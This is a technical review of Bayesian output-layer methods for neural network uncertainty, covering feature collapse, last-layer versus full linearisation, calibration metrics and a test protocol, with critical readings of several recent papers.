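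The filter can also run while the rest of the network is training, with each step updating the features by gradient descent and then the output layer by the filter. On ImageNet, after two passes through the training images, the filter reached 89.0% accuracy and an NLL of 0.374. Temperature scaling reached 88.8% and 0.389, and the variational layer 88.7% and 0.403. The filter matched the ordinary network's final results in 8.7 hours instead of 17.4. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, the filter had the worst NLL of the three.

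These are strong results for a method with no learning rate for the output layer, but its process noise $q$ needs retuning whenever the length of training changes. Marković and colleagues derive that $q$ should be inversely proportional to the square of the number of training steps, and tests on one size of DINOv3 agreed with this. They did not compare the filter with last-layer Laplace, the obvious alternative for someone who already has a trained classifier.

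### Choosing a method

Last-layer Laplace is the easiest starting point for an existing classifier, and the exact formula is the easiest for regression. The alternatives are most useful when the features need further training anyway.

| Choice | Starting point | Alternative | Cost or risk of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Fixed | Joint training with the output posterior | Training the whole network, at about 5% more time per batch with a variational layer |
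| Prior mean | Zero | Pretrained output weights, if the current data are new and the outputs mean the same | No extra computation, but a wrong mean doesn't widen the uncertainty |
| Prior variance | Rescale the features, then minimise NLL on held-out data | Marginal likelihood, if labelled data are too scarce to hold any out | No validation data needed, but unreliable if the features have overfitted |
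| Prior variance for detecting unfamiliar inputs | Include some unfamiliar inputs in the validation data | A fixed default of 1 | No tuning, but the resulting confidence far from the data is arbitrary |
| Inference for regression | Exact formula | Variational layer, if the features are still changing | Gradient training, with results that can depend on the optimiser |
| Inference for classification | Last-layer Laplace with the probit formula | Closed-form filter | Two matrix factorisations per batch, and process noise that needs tuning |

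## What fixed features leave out of the uncertainty

A Bayesian output layer represents uncertainty about how to combine the features, but it treats the features as known. If a network computes the same features for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, the two get the same prediction with the same confidence. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the largest direct comparison, extending the Bayesian treatment from the output layer to all the weights of a trained network brought almost no benefit. Deep ensembles, whose members each learn their own features, worked better than either.

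### How an unfamiliar input can look familiar

The earlier two-weight model had 24 training points at $(1, 0)$, a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1. Suppose its two inputs now go into a small linear network with two features. If the features copy the inputs, a new input $(1, 5)$ has features $(1, 5)$. The second feature is 0 at every training point, so the second output weight keeps its prior variance of 1, and the epistemic variance at the new input is $1/97 + 25 = 25.01$.

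Now suppose training has shrunk every first-layer weight on the second input to zero. The new input then has features $(1, 0)$, the same as the training points, and its epistemic variance is 0.0103. Raising the prior variance of the output weights to 100 increases this only to 0.0104. The output layer's calculation is correct for these features, but they no longer distinguish the unusual input from the training points.

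This is an extreme case of feature collapse, in which a model discards important parts of its input during training (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*). Kristiadi and colleagues proved a limit on confidence far from the data, but it doesn't help here because it relies on features that grow with distance.

Ordinary training encourages collapse because the loss depends on the features only through the predictions. Keeping a property that doesn't help to predict the label, such as the background colour in photographs of cats and dogs, doesn't lower the loss. If the property affects the logits, it adds noise to them, which gradient descent reduces. Weight decay removes what is left of the property in the features. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks to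 under 1% of its initial size in 100,000 steps.

Charpentier and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane, whose centres differ in only one coordinate. A network can separate the classes using that coordinate alone. In their plots, some trained networks mapped the whole plane onto a line, so points far from both classes overlapped with the training data.

### Keeping more of the input in the features

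One remedy is to stop the network from moving distant inputs close together. A layer with a residual connection computes $x + g(x)$, where $x$ is its input. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c < 1$, two inputs stay at least $1 - c$ times as far apart as before. With $c = 0.5$, four such layers preserve at least a sixteenth of the original distance. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by capping how much each layer can stretch its input.

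In Charpentier and colleagues' tests, this constraint reduced collapse, but most of the effect came from the residual connections. This is unsurprising, because the guarantee requires a cap below 1 and the caps that worked best were 4 and 5. The constraint improved the detection of out-of-distribution images on simple tasks such as MNIST, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical images. It also made predictions worse on some altered images. For example, a network constrained to preserve colour did worse on coloured digits after training on grey ones. Another remedy, which penalises features from which a decoder can't reconstruct the input, did not prevent collapse even in two dimensions.

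Training the features together with the uncertainty method might also help. Charpentier and colleagues compared this with fixed features for two methods, after pretraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) estimates the density of the training features and assigns high uncertainty where it is low. Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) places a Gaussian process on the features. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, averaged over five datasets.

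| Method | Fixed features | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| NatPN | 0.535 | 0.639 |
| NatPN, last layer of the feature network reset | 0.619 | 0.690 |
| DUE | 0.748 | 0.747 |

With fixed features, NatPN's AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The features of the house numbers fell in regions where the training features were denser than they were around the familiar test images. Joint training raised the AUROC to 0.65. Charpentier and colleagues recommend joint training in general, but it made no difference to detection with DUE, which uses a Gaussian process on the features. A Gaussian process is much closer to a Bayesian output layer than NatPN's density estimate is.

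Better features helped both NatPN and DUE. With a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.891 for NatPN and from 0.817 to 0.902 for DUE. Changing the prior didn't help, as DUE's AUROC on CIFAR-100 stayed between 0.757 and 0.762 across five choices of kernel for its Gaussian process. This is what one would expect if the features were limiting performance, because a prior on top of them can't restore information they have lost.

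### Early doubts about the output layer

The regression version of the method is also called the neural linear model. Ober and Rasmussen benchmarked it in 2019 and found that it generally performed well on standard regression datasets, but only with careful hyperparameter tuning, even though the last step has an exact formula.

Watson and others went further in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks* (2021). According to Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), Watson and others argued that the features can overfit, which limits the quality of the uncertainty. Choosing features by maximising the marginal likelihood does not prevent this, so Watson and others added a term to that objective. Both papers concern how to train and tune the features, and neither settles whether a network with good features also needs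 uncertainty about its earlier weights.

### All the weights or only the last layer

Wilson and colleagues tested that directly. They start from a trained network with weights $\hat w$ and approximate it by a function that is linear in the weights:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; \hat w) + J(x)\,(w - \hat w),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. One version allows every weight to vary. The other allows only the output weights to vary, in which case $J(x)$ is simply the feature vector. Both are Bayesian linear models built on the same trained network.

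In principle, the full version can recover information that the features have lost. In the collapsed network above, the first feature's weight on the second input is zero, but the output's gradient with respect to that weight is not. If the output weight on the first feature is 1, this gradient is 5 at the input $(1, 5)$. The training data do not constrain that weight, so it keeps its prior variance of 1 and adds 25 to the predictive variance. The full version gives a predictive variance of 25.01, compared with 0.0103 for the last-layer version. This can fail in a ReLU network, because the gradient is zero for a hidden unit that is switched off or has no effect on the output.

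#### The theory

Wilson and colleagues compared the two versions by their marginal likelihood in networks with random, untrained weights. In their analysis, the number of training examples and the width of every layer grow in proportion. When each layer has far more units than there are training examples, both versions reach the best possible marginal likelihood with a suitable prior scale. When there are far more examples than units, only the full version can reach it. The second case is common in practice. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.

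They argue that this one advantage of the full version disappears with training. In their experiments on simulated data, image datasets and small regression datasets, the last-layer version ended up with the better marginal likelihood.

This theory supports the last layer less than it seems to. It assumes that the labels are independent standard Gaussian noise, unrelated to the inputs, and fitting such labels has little to do with recognising an unfamiliar input. A model reaches the best possible negative log marginal likelihood, $(1 + \ln 2\pi)/2 \approx 1.42$ per example, by treating every label as noise.

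The result after training is also nearly guaranteed. The trained network's output serves as the prior mean, so almost no error remains and the marginal likelihood mainly penalises prior variance. With the same prior scale, the full version is penalised more because it includes all the variance of the last-layer version plus some from the earlier weights. A model with no epistemic uncertainty would score even better. The cause is using the data twice, which also makes a prior centred on trained weights collapse to a point.

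#### The experiments

To draw a posterior sample, Wilson and colleagues add random noise to the trained weights and then run gradient descent on the linearised model. In regression the descent fits the training targets, and in classification it fits the trained network's outputs. The descent corrects the noise in directions that the training data constrain and leaves it in the others.

The method assumes noise-free data, which is a problem for the last-layer version. If there are more training outputs than output weights and the features are not redundant, a complete fit removes all the noise and leaves no uncertainty. Features of large networks are often nearly redundant, so stopping the descent early leaves some noise, and the number of steps then partly determines the uncertainty.

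The last-layer version had the better average NLL on seven of nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. Most differences were within the reported variation between runs. The clearest difference was on a dataset of songs, where the last-layer version had an NLL of 0.397 and the full version 0.646. Calibration errors were at most 0.012 for both versions.

For images, Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on FashionMNIST and ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured how well the variance of the predicted probabilities separated correct predictions from mistakes and from predictions on unfamiliar images. They repeated both tests with the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty. Neither version was consistently better, but the last-layer version needed much less time and memory. Deep ensembles did best where they were tested, which excluded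 ImageNet because of the computation required.

The language test used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The scores are AUROCs for separating correct answers from mistakes, with standard deviations over five runs.

| | AUROC | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

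The difference in AUROC is within the variation between runs. But the test used only familiar reviews, so it gives no evidence about unfamiliar text, where feature collapse would do the most harm.

Between these two approximations, the experiments strongly favour the last layer. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves, but this goes beyond their evidence. Both approximations describe small changes around one trained network, so neither represents the very different features that another training run might have found. Deep ensembles, which do include such differences, performed best.

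### Correcting the output layer for earlier weights

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, reach a less favourable conclusion about the plain output layer. They argue that it underestimates epistemic uncertainty because it ignores the earlier weights, and propose a correction that needs little extra computation:

1. For each training input, compute the features $h$ and the gradient of the output with respect to all the earlier weights.
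2. Find the matrix $A$ for which $Ah$ best predicts that gradient, by least squares.
3. Use Bayesian linear regression on the features as before, but with prior covariance $I + A^\top A$ on the output weights instead of $I$.

The posterior covariance of the output weights becomes

$$S = \left(\left(I + A^\top A\right)^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n h_n h_n^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The correction therefore amounts to widening the prior in the directions where the earlier weights have the most influence. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the correction never reduces the predictive variance. But the variance still depends only on the features, so the correction can't fix feature collapse. The table shows each approach applied to the earlier example.

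| Model | Epistemic variance at $(1, 0)$ | Epistemic variance at $(1, 5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, features copy both inputs | 0.0103 | 25.01 |
| Output layer, collapsed features | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| Output layer, collapsed features, corrected prior | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| All weights linearised, collapsed features | 0.0104 | 25.01 |

The correction still helped in their experiments. The next table compares it with a plain output layer on the same trained network and with the variational layer of Harrison and colleagues. The first five rows give NLL. In the wine detection test, red wines were familiar and white wines unfamiliar. The last two rows come from a task in which the model repeatedly chooses an action and receives only that action's reward, so a model with too little uncertainty stops exploring too soon. Regret is the reward lost relative to the best choices, divided by the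 loss from choosing at random.

| Test | Plain | Corrected | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Detecting white wines, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Regret, easiest version | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Regret, hardest version | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

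The plain layer clearly had too little uncertainty in the exploration task. But the variational layer did about as well as the correction in most rows, even though, like the plain layer, it treats only the output weights as Bayesian. The gains therefore don't require modeling uncertainty in the earlier weights. Since the correction works by widening the prior, a plain output layer with a carefully tuned prior variance might achieve much of the improvement. None of the main comparisons separates the effect of a wider prior from the effect of accounting for uncertainty in the earlier weights.

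On CIFAR-10, the correction reduced ECE from 0.046 to 0.029 and raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.88 to 0.91. Monte Carlo dropout, which requires training a different network, was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.92.

### Early layers in language models

Evidence that earlier layers matter also comes from language models. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh et al., 2025) studied models that send each piece of text through a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. After fine-tuning, the researchers applied a Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix of every expert, then repeated this leaving out one quarter of the model's layers at a time. Each cell gives ECE and NLL on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

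| Layers with a Bayesian treatment | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161, 0.99 | 0.164, 1.1 |
| All except the first quarter | 0.135, 0.89 | 0.152, 1.10 |
| All except the second quarter | 0.096, 0.75 | 0.101, 0.83 |
| All except the third quarter | 0.079, 0.70 | 0.087, 0.75 |
| All except the last quarter | 0.066, 0.65 | 0.071, 0.69 |
| All | 0.058, 0.60 | 0.059, 0.6 |

Leaving out the first quarter undid 75% of the improvement in ECE for one model and 89% for the other, while leaving out the last quarter undid only about a tenth. Dialameh and colleagues conclude that the early experts contain more of the information relevant to uncertainty.

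A simpler explanation is that noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the same posterior width there could change the output more. These models were badly overconfident, so almost any added variance would improve their ECE. The ablation may therefore show which layers add the most variance rather than which carry the most useful information. Temperature scaling would have helped distinguish the two, but the results tables don't include it.

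The ablation also used only one dataset, had no error bars, and included no version in which only the output layer was Bayesian. The results are a reason to test early layers in a language model, but not evidence that a well-tuned output layer would fail.

### Features that avoid uncertain weights

When the features and the output layer train together, the features can also change in a way that hides uncertainty about the output weights. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, found this in graph neural networks that predicted molecular properties from a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. The networks had 64 features and a mean-field Bayesian output layer.

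More training data made the predictions more certain, as expected, but the posterior of the output weights became wider. Its average standard deviation rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%. The formula for the epistemic variance shows how both can happen. If $h_i$ is a feature and $s_i$ the posterior standard deviation of its output weight, the variance is

$$\sum_i h_i^2 s_i^2.$$

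Suppose two features both equal 1 and their weights both have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of their weighted sum is 0.005. If training changes the features to 1.4 and 0.05 and the standard deviations to 0.03 and 0.20, the average standard deviation more than doubles, but the variance of the sum falls to 0.0019. The sum now depends mostly on the feature whose weight is well determined. The weight on the other feature hardly affects the fit, so the KL term moves its posterior towards the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1 in these networks.

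Choi and colleagues then added penalties that made it harder for the features to shift in this way. Predictive uncertainty rose, which supports their explanation, but the predictions became less accurate. They acknowledge that the penalties also changed other properties of the features. When they instead rewarded the shift, uncertainty fell without a change in accuracy or average calibration. Rewarding the shift also strengthened the statistical link between a molecule's uncertainty and how sparsely the training data covered its features.

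This means that the average width of the output posterior is a poor measure of how much a jointly trained model has learned. It also suggests a risk of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because features that rely on well-determined weights give low variance for any input that activates them. The experiments don't measure this risk, because the test molecules came from the same datasets as the training molecules. They also don't apply to a network whose features were fixed before the Bayesian stage.

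### Averaging over many sets of features

A fuller Bayesian treatment would average over features as well as output weights. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, do this exactly by restricting the earlier weights to a finite list of settings, each of which gives one set of features. For each set, Bayesian linear regression gives an exact Gaussian prediction and a marginal likelihood. The full prediction is the average of these Gaussians, weighted by marginal likelihood if all the sets have equal prior probability.

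The total variance is the average variance within the sets of features plus the variance between their mean predictions. For example, two sets of features might predict 1 and 3 for a new input, each with a variance of 0.1.

| Advantage of the first set in log marginal likelihood | Weights | Variance of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.13 |

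A model with only one of these sets would give a variance of 0.1 in every row. How much uncertainty it leaves out depends on whether the data clearly favour one set.

Fisher and Marzouk tried 200,000 random sets of features in networks with one hidden layer. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the sets had a weight above one in a million, which is a fifth of what each set would have if all were weighted equally. With more inputs and about as many training examples as features, a single set often dominated. In many other cases, the prediction averaged over the sets had several separate peaks, which no single set could represent.

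Random features might have missed the best ones, so a further test used 1,000 sets of features constructed so that they should fit the training data equally well. These sets still gave different predictions for new inputs. The spread in predictions didn't shrink when the network and the dataset grew in proportion, which raises the possibility that the full Bayesian answer is itself too uncertain to be useful.

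These networks were small, and none of the features came from ordinary training, which may find a much narrower range of solutions. The calculation still shows a part of the uncertainty that one trained network misses, even with a perfect posterior over its output weights. Deep ensembles capture some of it by averaging over a few trained sets of features. Fitting a Bayesian output layer to each member would add the variance within each set, but this approach requires training several networks.

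### Which claims conflict

The most direct disagreement is between Wilson and colleagues and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, though part of it is only apparent. With the same prior scale, including the earlier weights can never reduce the variance, so an output layer alone gives less uncertainty than the fully linearised network. But more variance is not necessarily better, and a different prior scale could offset an overall difference in variance. Such a difference wouldn't affect the AUROC scores in Wilson and colleagues' image and language tests.

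The practical claims do conflict. Wilson and colleagues found no benefit from including the earlier weights, while Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues attribute their gains to an approximation of those weights. Their main results leave out the fully linearised network, which they show only in a one-dimensional illustration, so those results don't show that it would have done better. An experiment could settle this by comparing the full linearisation, the corrected layer and a plain layer on the same set of trained networks, with the prior scale tuned separately for each.

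The mixture-of-experts and GPT-2 experiments measured different things, so their results may not conflict, though they seem to. Dialameh and colleagues measured how far confidence was from accuracy, and Wilson and colleagues measured whether uncertainty was higher for mistakes. Early layers could matter for the first measure but not the second.

A finding that the last layer is sufficient for one trained network doesn't contradict the other studies, because they addressed different questions. Charpentier and colleagues varied how the features were trained, Choi and colleagues examined how features and output weights adapt to each other, and Fisher and Marzouk averaged over different features.

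Someone with a trained network can check for feature collapse before choosing a Bayesian method. The check needs some unfamiliar inputs of the kind that matter for the application:

1. Compute the features of these inputs and of familiar inputs that the network didn't train on.
2. Train a flexible classifier on part of both sets to tell them apart from their features alone.
3. Measure its AUROC on the rest.

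If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the features probably don't capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and tuning the output layer's prior is unlikely to help. The first thing to try is features from broader pretraining. If the AUROC is high but the output layer is still confident about the unfamiliar inputs, the features do capture the difference, and the prior or its scale is worth changing.

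## Judging whether a two-stage model is calibrated

A two-stage model needs separate tests for calibration on familiar data, calibration on shifted data, and detection of unfamiliar inputs, because doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) used a two-stage scheme to reduce the ECE of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.059 to 0.013, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Retraining the last layers without the probabilistic part achieved about 80% of the reduction in ECE, so a fair test also needs several baselines, including one retrained this way.

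### A test protocol

1. Set aside test data that neither stage has used. Keep separate validation data for choosing the prior variance, the number of epochs and anything else that affects confidence. If someone else trained the first network, check that their training data didn't include the test set.
2. Include four baselines: the first-stage network unchanged, the same network with temperature scaling, the same network with its last layers retrained in the ordinary way, and a deep ensemble. Give every method the same validation data.
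3. Apply temperature scaling to the two-stage model and the ensemble as well. If this helps a lot, their overall confidence was at the wrong level.
4. For a classifier, report accuracy, NLL and ECE, along with the number of bins. For regression, report NLL, the interval score and the coverage of intervals at two or more levels, such as 50% and 95%.
5. Repeat both stages with at least five random seeds. Repeating only the Bayesian stage leaves out the variation between first-stage networks.
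6. Vary the prior scale as in the basic sensitivity check described earlier, and report every measure at each value.
7. Measure calibration again on shifted data that still have correct answers, such as blurred photographs or scans from another hospital. Don't retune anything on these data.
8. Measure AUROC on inputs that have no correct answer among the classes. Report inputs that resemble the training data separately from obviously different ones.

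If someone might attack the model, adversarial inputs need their own test. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a Bayesian network was less uncertain about adversarial images than about ordinary ones.

### What temperature scaling can do

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$. The user chooses $T$ by minimising NLL on validation data, which takes seconds. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and the predicted class never changes. The counterpart for regression multiplies every predictive standard deviation by one number $s$. Validation NLL is lowest when $s^2$ equals the average of $(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$.

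Like temperature scaling, the probit formula for last-layer Laplace divides the logit in a two-class problem, but by a number that depends on the logit's variance. If that variance were the same for every input, temperature scaling could reproduce the Bayesian predictions exactly. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar input both have a logit of 4, with variances of 0.1 and 10. Laplace gives them confidences of 98% and 86%. Temperature scaling gives both the same confidence, which is 97% when $T = 1.2$.

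A Bayesian output layer may therefore do no better than temperature scaling on familiar data but still be more useful on unfamiliar inputs. If it does no better on either, temperature scaling is the better choice because it is simpler.

### How many test points are enough

Suppose that a model's 95% intervals really do cover 95% of new targets. With $n$ independent test points, the measured coverage has a standard error of

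$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}},$$

which is 0.7 percentage points for $n = 1{,}000$. A measured coverage of 94% is then no evidence of a problem, but 92% is more than four standard errors too low. With 100 test points the standard error is 2.2 points, and even 92% would be unremarkable.

Test points from the same patient, image or storm aren't independent. If each patient contributes $m$ points whose hits and misses have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of points is $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$. For 1,000 points from 100 patients with $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number is only 182, and the standard error rises to 1.6 percentage points. Resampling whole patients instead of single points gives realistic error bars.

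Overall coverage can also hide errors that cancel out. A model with 98% coverage for half of the patients and 92% for the other half has 95% coverage overall.

ECE has a different problem, because random variation biases it upward. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, spread evenly over ten bins with an accuracy of about 80% in each, chance alone makes the accuracy in a bin differ from the confidence by about 0.03 on average. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.03 rather than zero. With 10,000 predictions it is about 0.01. You can estimate this baseline for a real model by drawing artificial labels from its predicted probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this a few hundred times. A measured ECE within the resulting range is not evidence of miscalibration.

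### Retraining the head without the probabilistic part

Jordahn and Olmos separate the components of the second stage most clearly. They first trained a 28-layer image classifier in the ordinary way. They then froze its convolutional layers, replaced everything after them (the head) with three new layers, and trained those on the same data. In one version of this second stage, they used the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

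The other version was variational. For each image, the new layers output a mean and a variance for every feature in the last hidden layer, and a KL term pulls the resulting Gaussian towards a standard Gaussian prior. Each prediction is an average over ten draws of the features. Because the prior is on the features rather than the weights, the variance need not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the variance in a Bayesian output layer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about priors on weights.

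Each cell gives ECE, then NLL. SVHN is the dataset of house numbers. Within each dataset, accuracy differed between methods by at most 0.7 percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.059, 0.494 | 0.217, 2.259 | 0.035, 0.287 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.044, 0.297 | 0.152, 1.371 | 0.019, 0.193 |
| Retrained head | 0.022, 0.248 | 0.071, 1.133 | 0.004, 0.184 |
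| Retrained variational head | 0.013, 0.262 | 0.058, 1.202 | 0.005, 0.220 |

Ordinary retraining accounts for 80% of the total reduction in ECE on CIFAR-10, 92% on CIFAR-100 and all of it on SVHN. The variational head had a worse NLL than the ordinary retrained head on all three datasets. Jordahn and Olmos say that the variational head reduced ECE on SVHN by 87.64%, but that figure matches the reduction from the ordinary retrained head, and the variational head's reduction was 86.5%.

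The extra layers don't explain the gain, since a network with the larger head had an ECE of 0.067 on CIFAR-10 when all its layers trained together. Adding the variational part to this joint training lowered ECE to 0.047, a larger improvement than it gave with separate retraining. A vision transformer gave results similar to the convolutional network's, with an ECE of 0.137 before retraining, 0.018 after ordinary retraining and 0.012 with the variational head.

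Jordahn and Olmos suggest that a head on frozen features can't push examples arbitrarily far from the decision boundary, as joint training can. Early stopping may also contribute, since the ordinary head reached its best validation loss after only 1.2 epochs on average, which leaves little time for its logits to grow.

Three details weaken the comparison:

- An ECE of 0.152 after temperature scaling is suspiciously high. A temperature fitted to representative held-out data usually removes most of a network's overconfidence, so this baseline was probably weaker than it should have been.
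- The main results are for the best head sizes among the six tested. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary head's ECE ranged from 0.022 to 0.040 for sizes between 32 and 512, with almost the same accuracy. That range is wider than the difference between the ordinary and variational heads.
- The second stage ran with ten seeds, but always on the same first-stage network for each dataset. The small standard errors therefore don't include the variation between first-stage networks.

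The variational step can also worsen calibration. A much smaller network that didn't overfit started with an ECE of 0.010. The variational head raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 76.0% but more than tripled its ECE, to 0.033. Averaging over random features lowers confidence, so this network probably became underconfident.

### Calibration on familiar data

*BMDS-Net* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best calibration figures for a Bayesian output layer. The network outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. The first stage trains the whole network for 150 epochs. The second freezes everything except the last layer and trains a Gaussian distribution over that layer's weights for 30 epochs. The prior is a standard Gaussian. As in BayesAdapter, the pretrained weights only initialise the posterior mean and do not define the prior.

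| Method | Training cost | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Swin UNETR | 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0421 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 3 | 0.0035 | 0.0210 |
| BMDS-Net with Bayesian output layer | about 1.2 | 0.0037 | 0.0218 |

The Bayesian network nearly matches the ensemble with 40% as much training. The first row is Swin UNETR, the standard architecture on which BMDS-Net builds. BMDS-Net adds new modules and a different training loss as well as the Bayesian layer, so comparing it with the first row doesn't isolate the layer's effect. The new loss includes focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, and which Jordahn and Olmos list among the methods that improve uncertainty estimates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison covers the system as a whole. The ECE of BMDS-Net before its second stage, with and without temperature scaling, would show how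 much the Bayesian layer contributes.

The small ECE values can also be misleading because they pool predictions for individual voxels (three-dimensional pixels), most of which are obviously not tumour. If 98% of the predictions have a negligible gap between confidence and accuracy, and the 2% near tumour edges have a gap of 0.18, the ECE is only 0.0036, even though the confidence is badly wrong in the places a surgeon cares about. Reporting ECE separately for voxels near the predicted edge would reveal this.

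The millions of voxels come from only 188 patients, and the table has no error bars, so the difference between 0.0035 and 0.0037 means little. Those patients were also the validation group, although Zhou and colleagues had set aside another 63 for testing.

The computing time could be much lower than reported. Uncertainty estimates took 4.1 seconds per block of the scan, compared with 0.2 seconds for an ordinary prediction, because the whole network ran 20 times. Only the last layer is random, so its inputs need to be computed only once per block.

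*Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* offers a broader comparison involving a pretrained-weight prior. The task is to predict from satellite images of the US Great Plains whether a new storm will form within an hour. The training and validation data come from June and July 2020, and the 30,221 test examples come from June 2021. Each lead time from 10 to 60 minutes has a separate model.

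The first stage is an ordinary network with 15 convolutional layers. The MOPED version uses the narrow prior described earlier, whose scale is a tenth of each trained weight's magnitude. The other mean-field network starts from random weights and has a standard Gaussian prior. Further baselines are Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 100 networks, and the same ensemble with dropout.

The main measure is the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement in the Brier score over always predicting the overall frequency. The Brier score splits into three parts:

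$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{base rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate}).$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of predictions, so higher is better. Both disease models from the earlier example have a reliability of zero. Model A gives every patient the same probability, so its resolution and skill are also zero. Model B has a resolution of 0.077 and a skill of 0.48.

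| Method | 10 minutes ahead | Longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with dropout | Best | Best |
| MOPED | Better than the ordinary network | Slightly better than the ordinary network |
| Dropout | Similar to MOPED | Similar to MOPED |
| Mean-field, random start | Similar to MOPED | Worse than the ordinary network |

The ensemble with dropout had the best reliability overall and 8% to 20% more skill than the ordinary network, depending on the lead time. MOPED and dropout improved reliability by similar amounts. The randomly initialized network's loss of skill at longer lead times came mostly from lower resolution, so its main problem was telling storms from non-storms, not calibration.

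This is only weak evidence for centring the prior on trained weights. The two mean-field networks differ in their prior mean, prior scale, starting point and KL multiplier, which was 1 for MOPED and 1/3 for the randomly initialised network. The 1/3 was tuned only at the 10-minute lead time, which could by itself explain that network's poor results at longer lead times. MOPED converged within 10 epochs, much faster than the randomly initialised network. But dropout did about as well as MOPED without a second stage, and the baselines don't include temperature scaling.

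The nowcasting study also calls the uncertainty well calibrated because leaving out the most uncertain cases reduced forecast errors. Like MOPED's referral benchmark, this result shows only that the uncertainty ranks cases usefully.

The test data were also unlike the weather a forecaster would face. About 58% of the examples in the whole dataset contain a new storm, because the researchers discarded many of those without one. Suppose a model is calibrated for this mixture, but new storms form in only 5% of the places where a forecaster uses it. If nothing else differs, new storms would form in about 4% of the cases where the model gives a probability of 50%. The forecaster would have to correct for the base rate before using the probabilities.

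The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. They come from resampling single examples, which treats them as independent, but about 91% of the examples without a storm are the nearest neighbours of examples with one.

### Calibration under shift

The output heads that Jordahn and Olmos retrained stayed better calibrated than the ordinary network on shifted images, but no method was well calibrated. Each table cell lists ECE on corrupted or rotated test images, then the average AUROC for detecting images from two other datasets.

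| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.203, 0.891 | 0.405, 0.785 | 0.471, 0.945 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165, 0.872 | 0.296, 0.778 | 0.375, 0.934 |
| Retrained head | 0.116, 0.874 | 0.174, 0.823 | 0.310, 0.935 |
| Retrained variational head | 0.104, 0.821 | 0.143, 0.791 | 0.357, 0.872 |

The variational head's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.013 for clean images and 0.104 for corrupted ones, eight times as high. Anyone who tested only clean images would have greatly overestimated how reliable its confidence was on corrupted ones. The SVHN figures are harder to interpret because the images were rotated by up to 180 degrees. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a confident "9" counts as a mistake even though most people would give the same answer.

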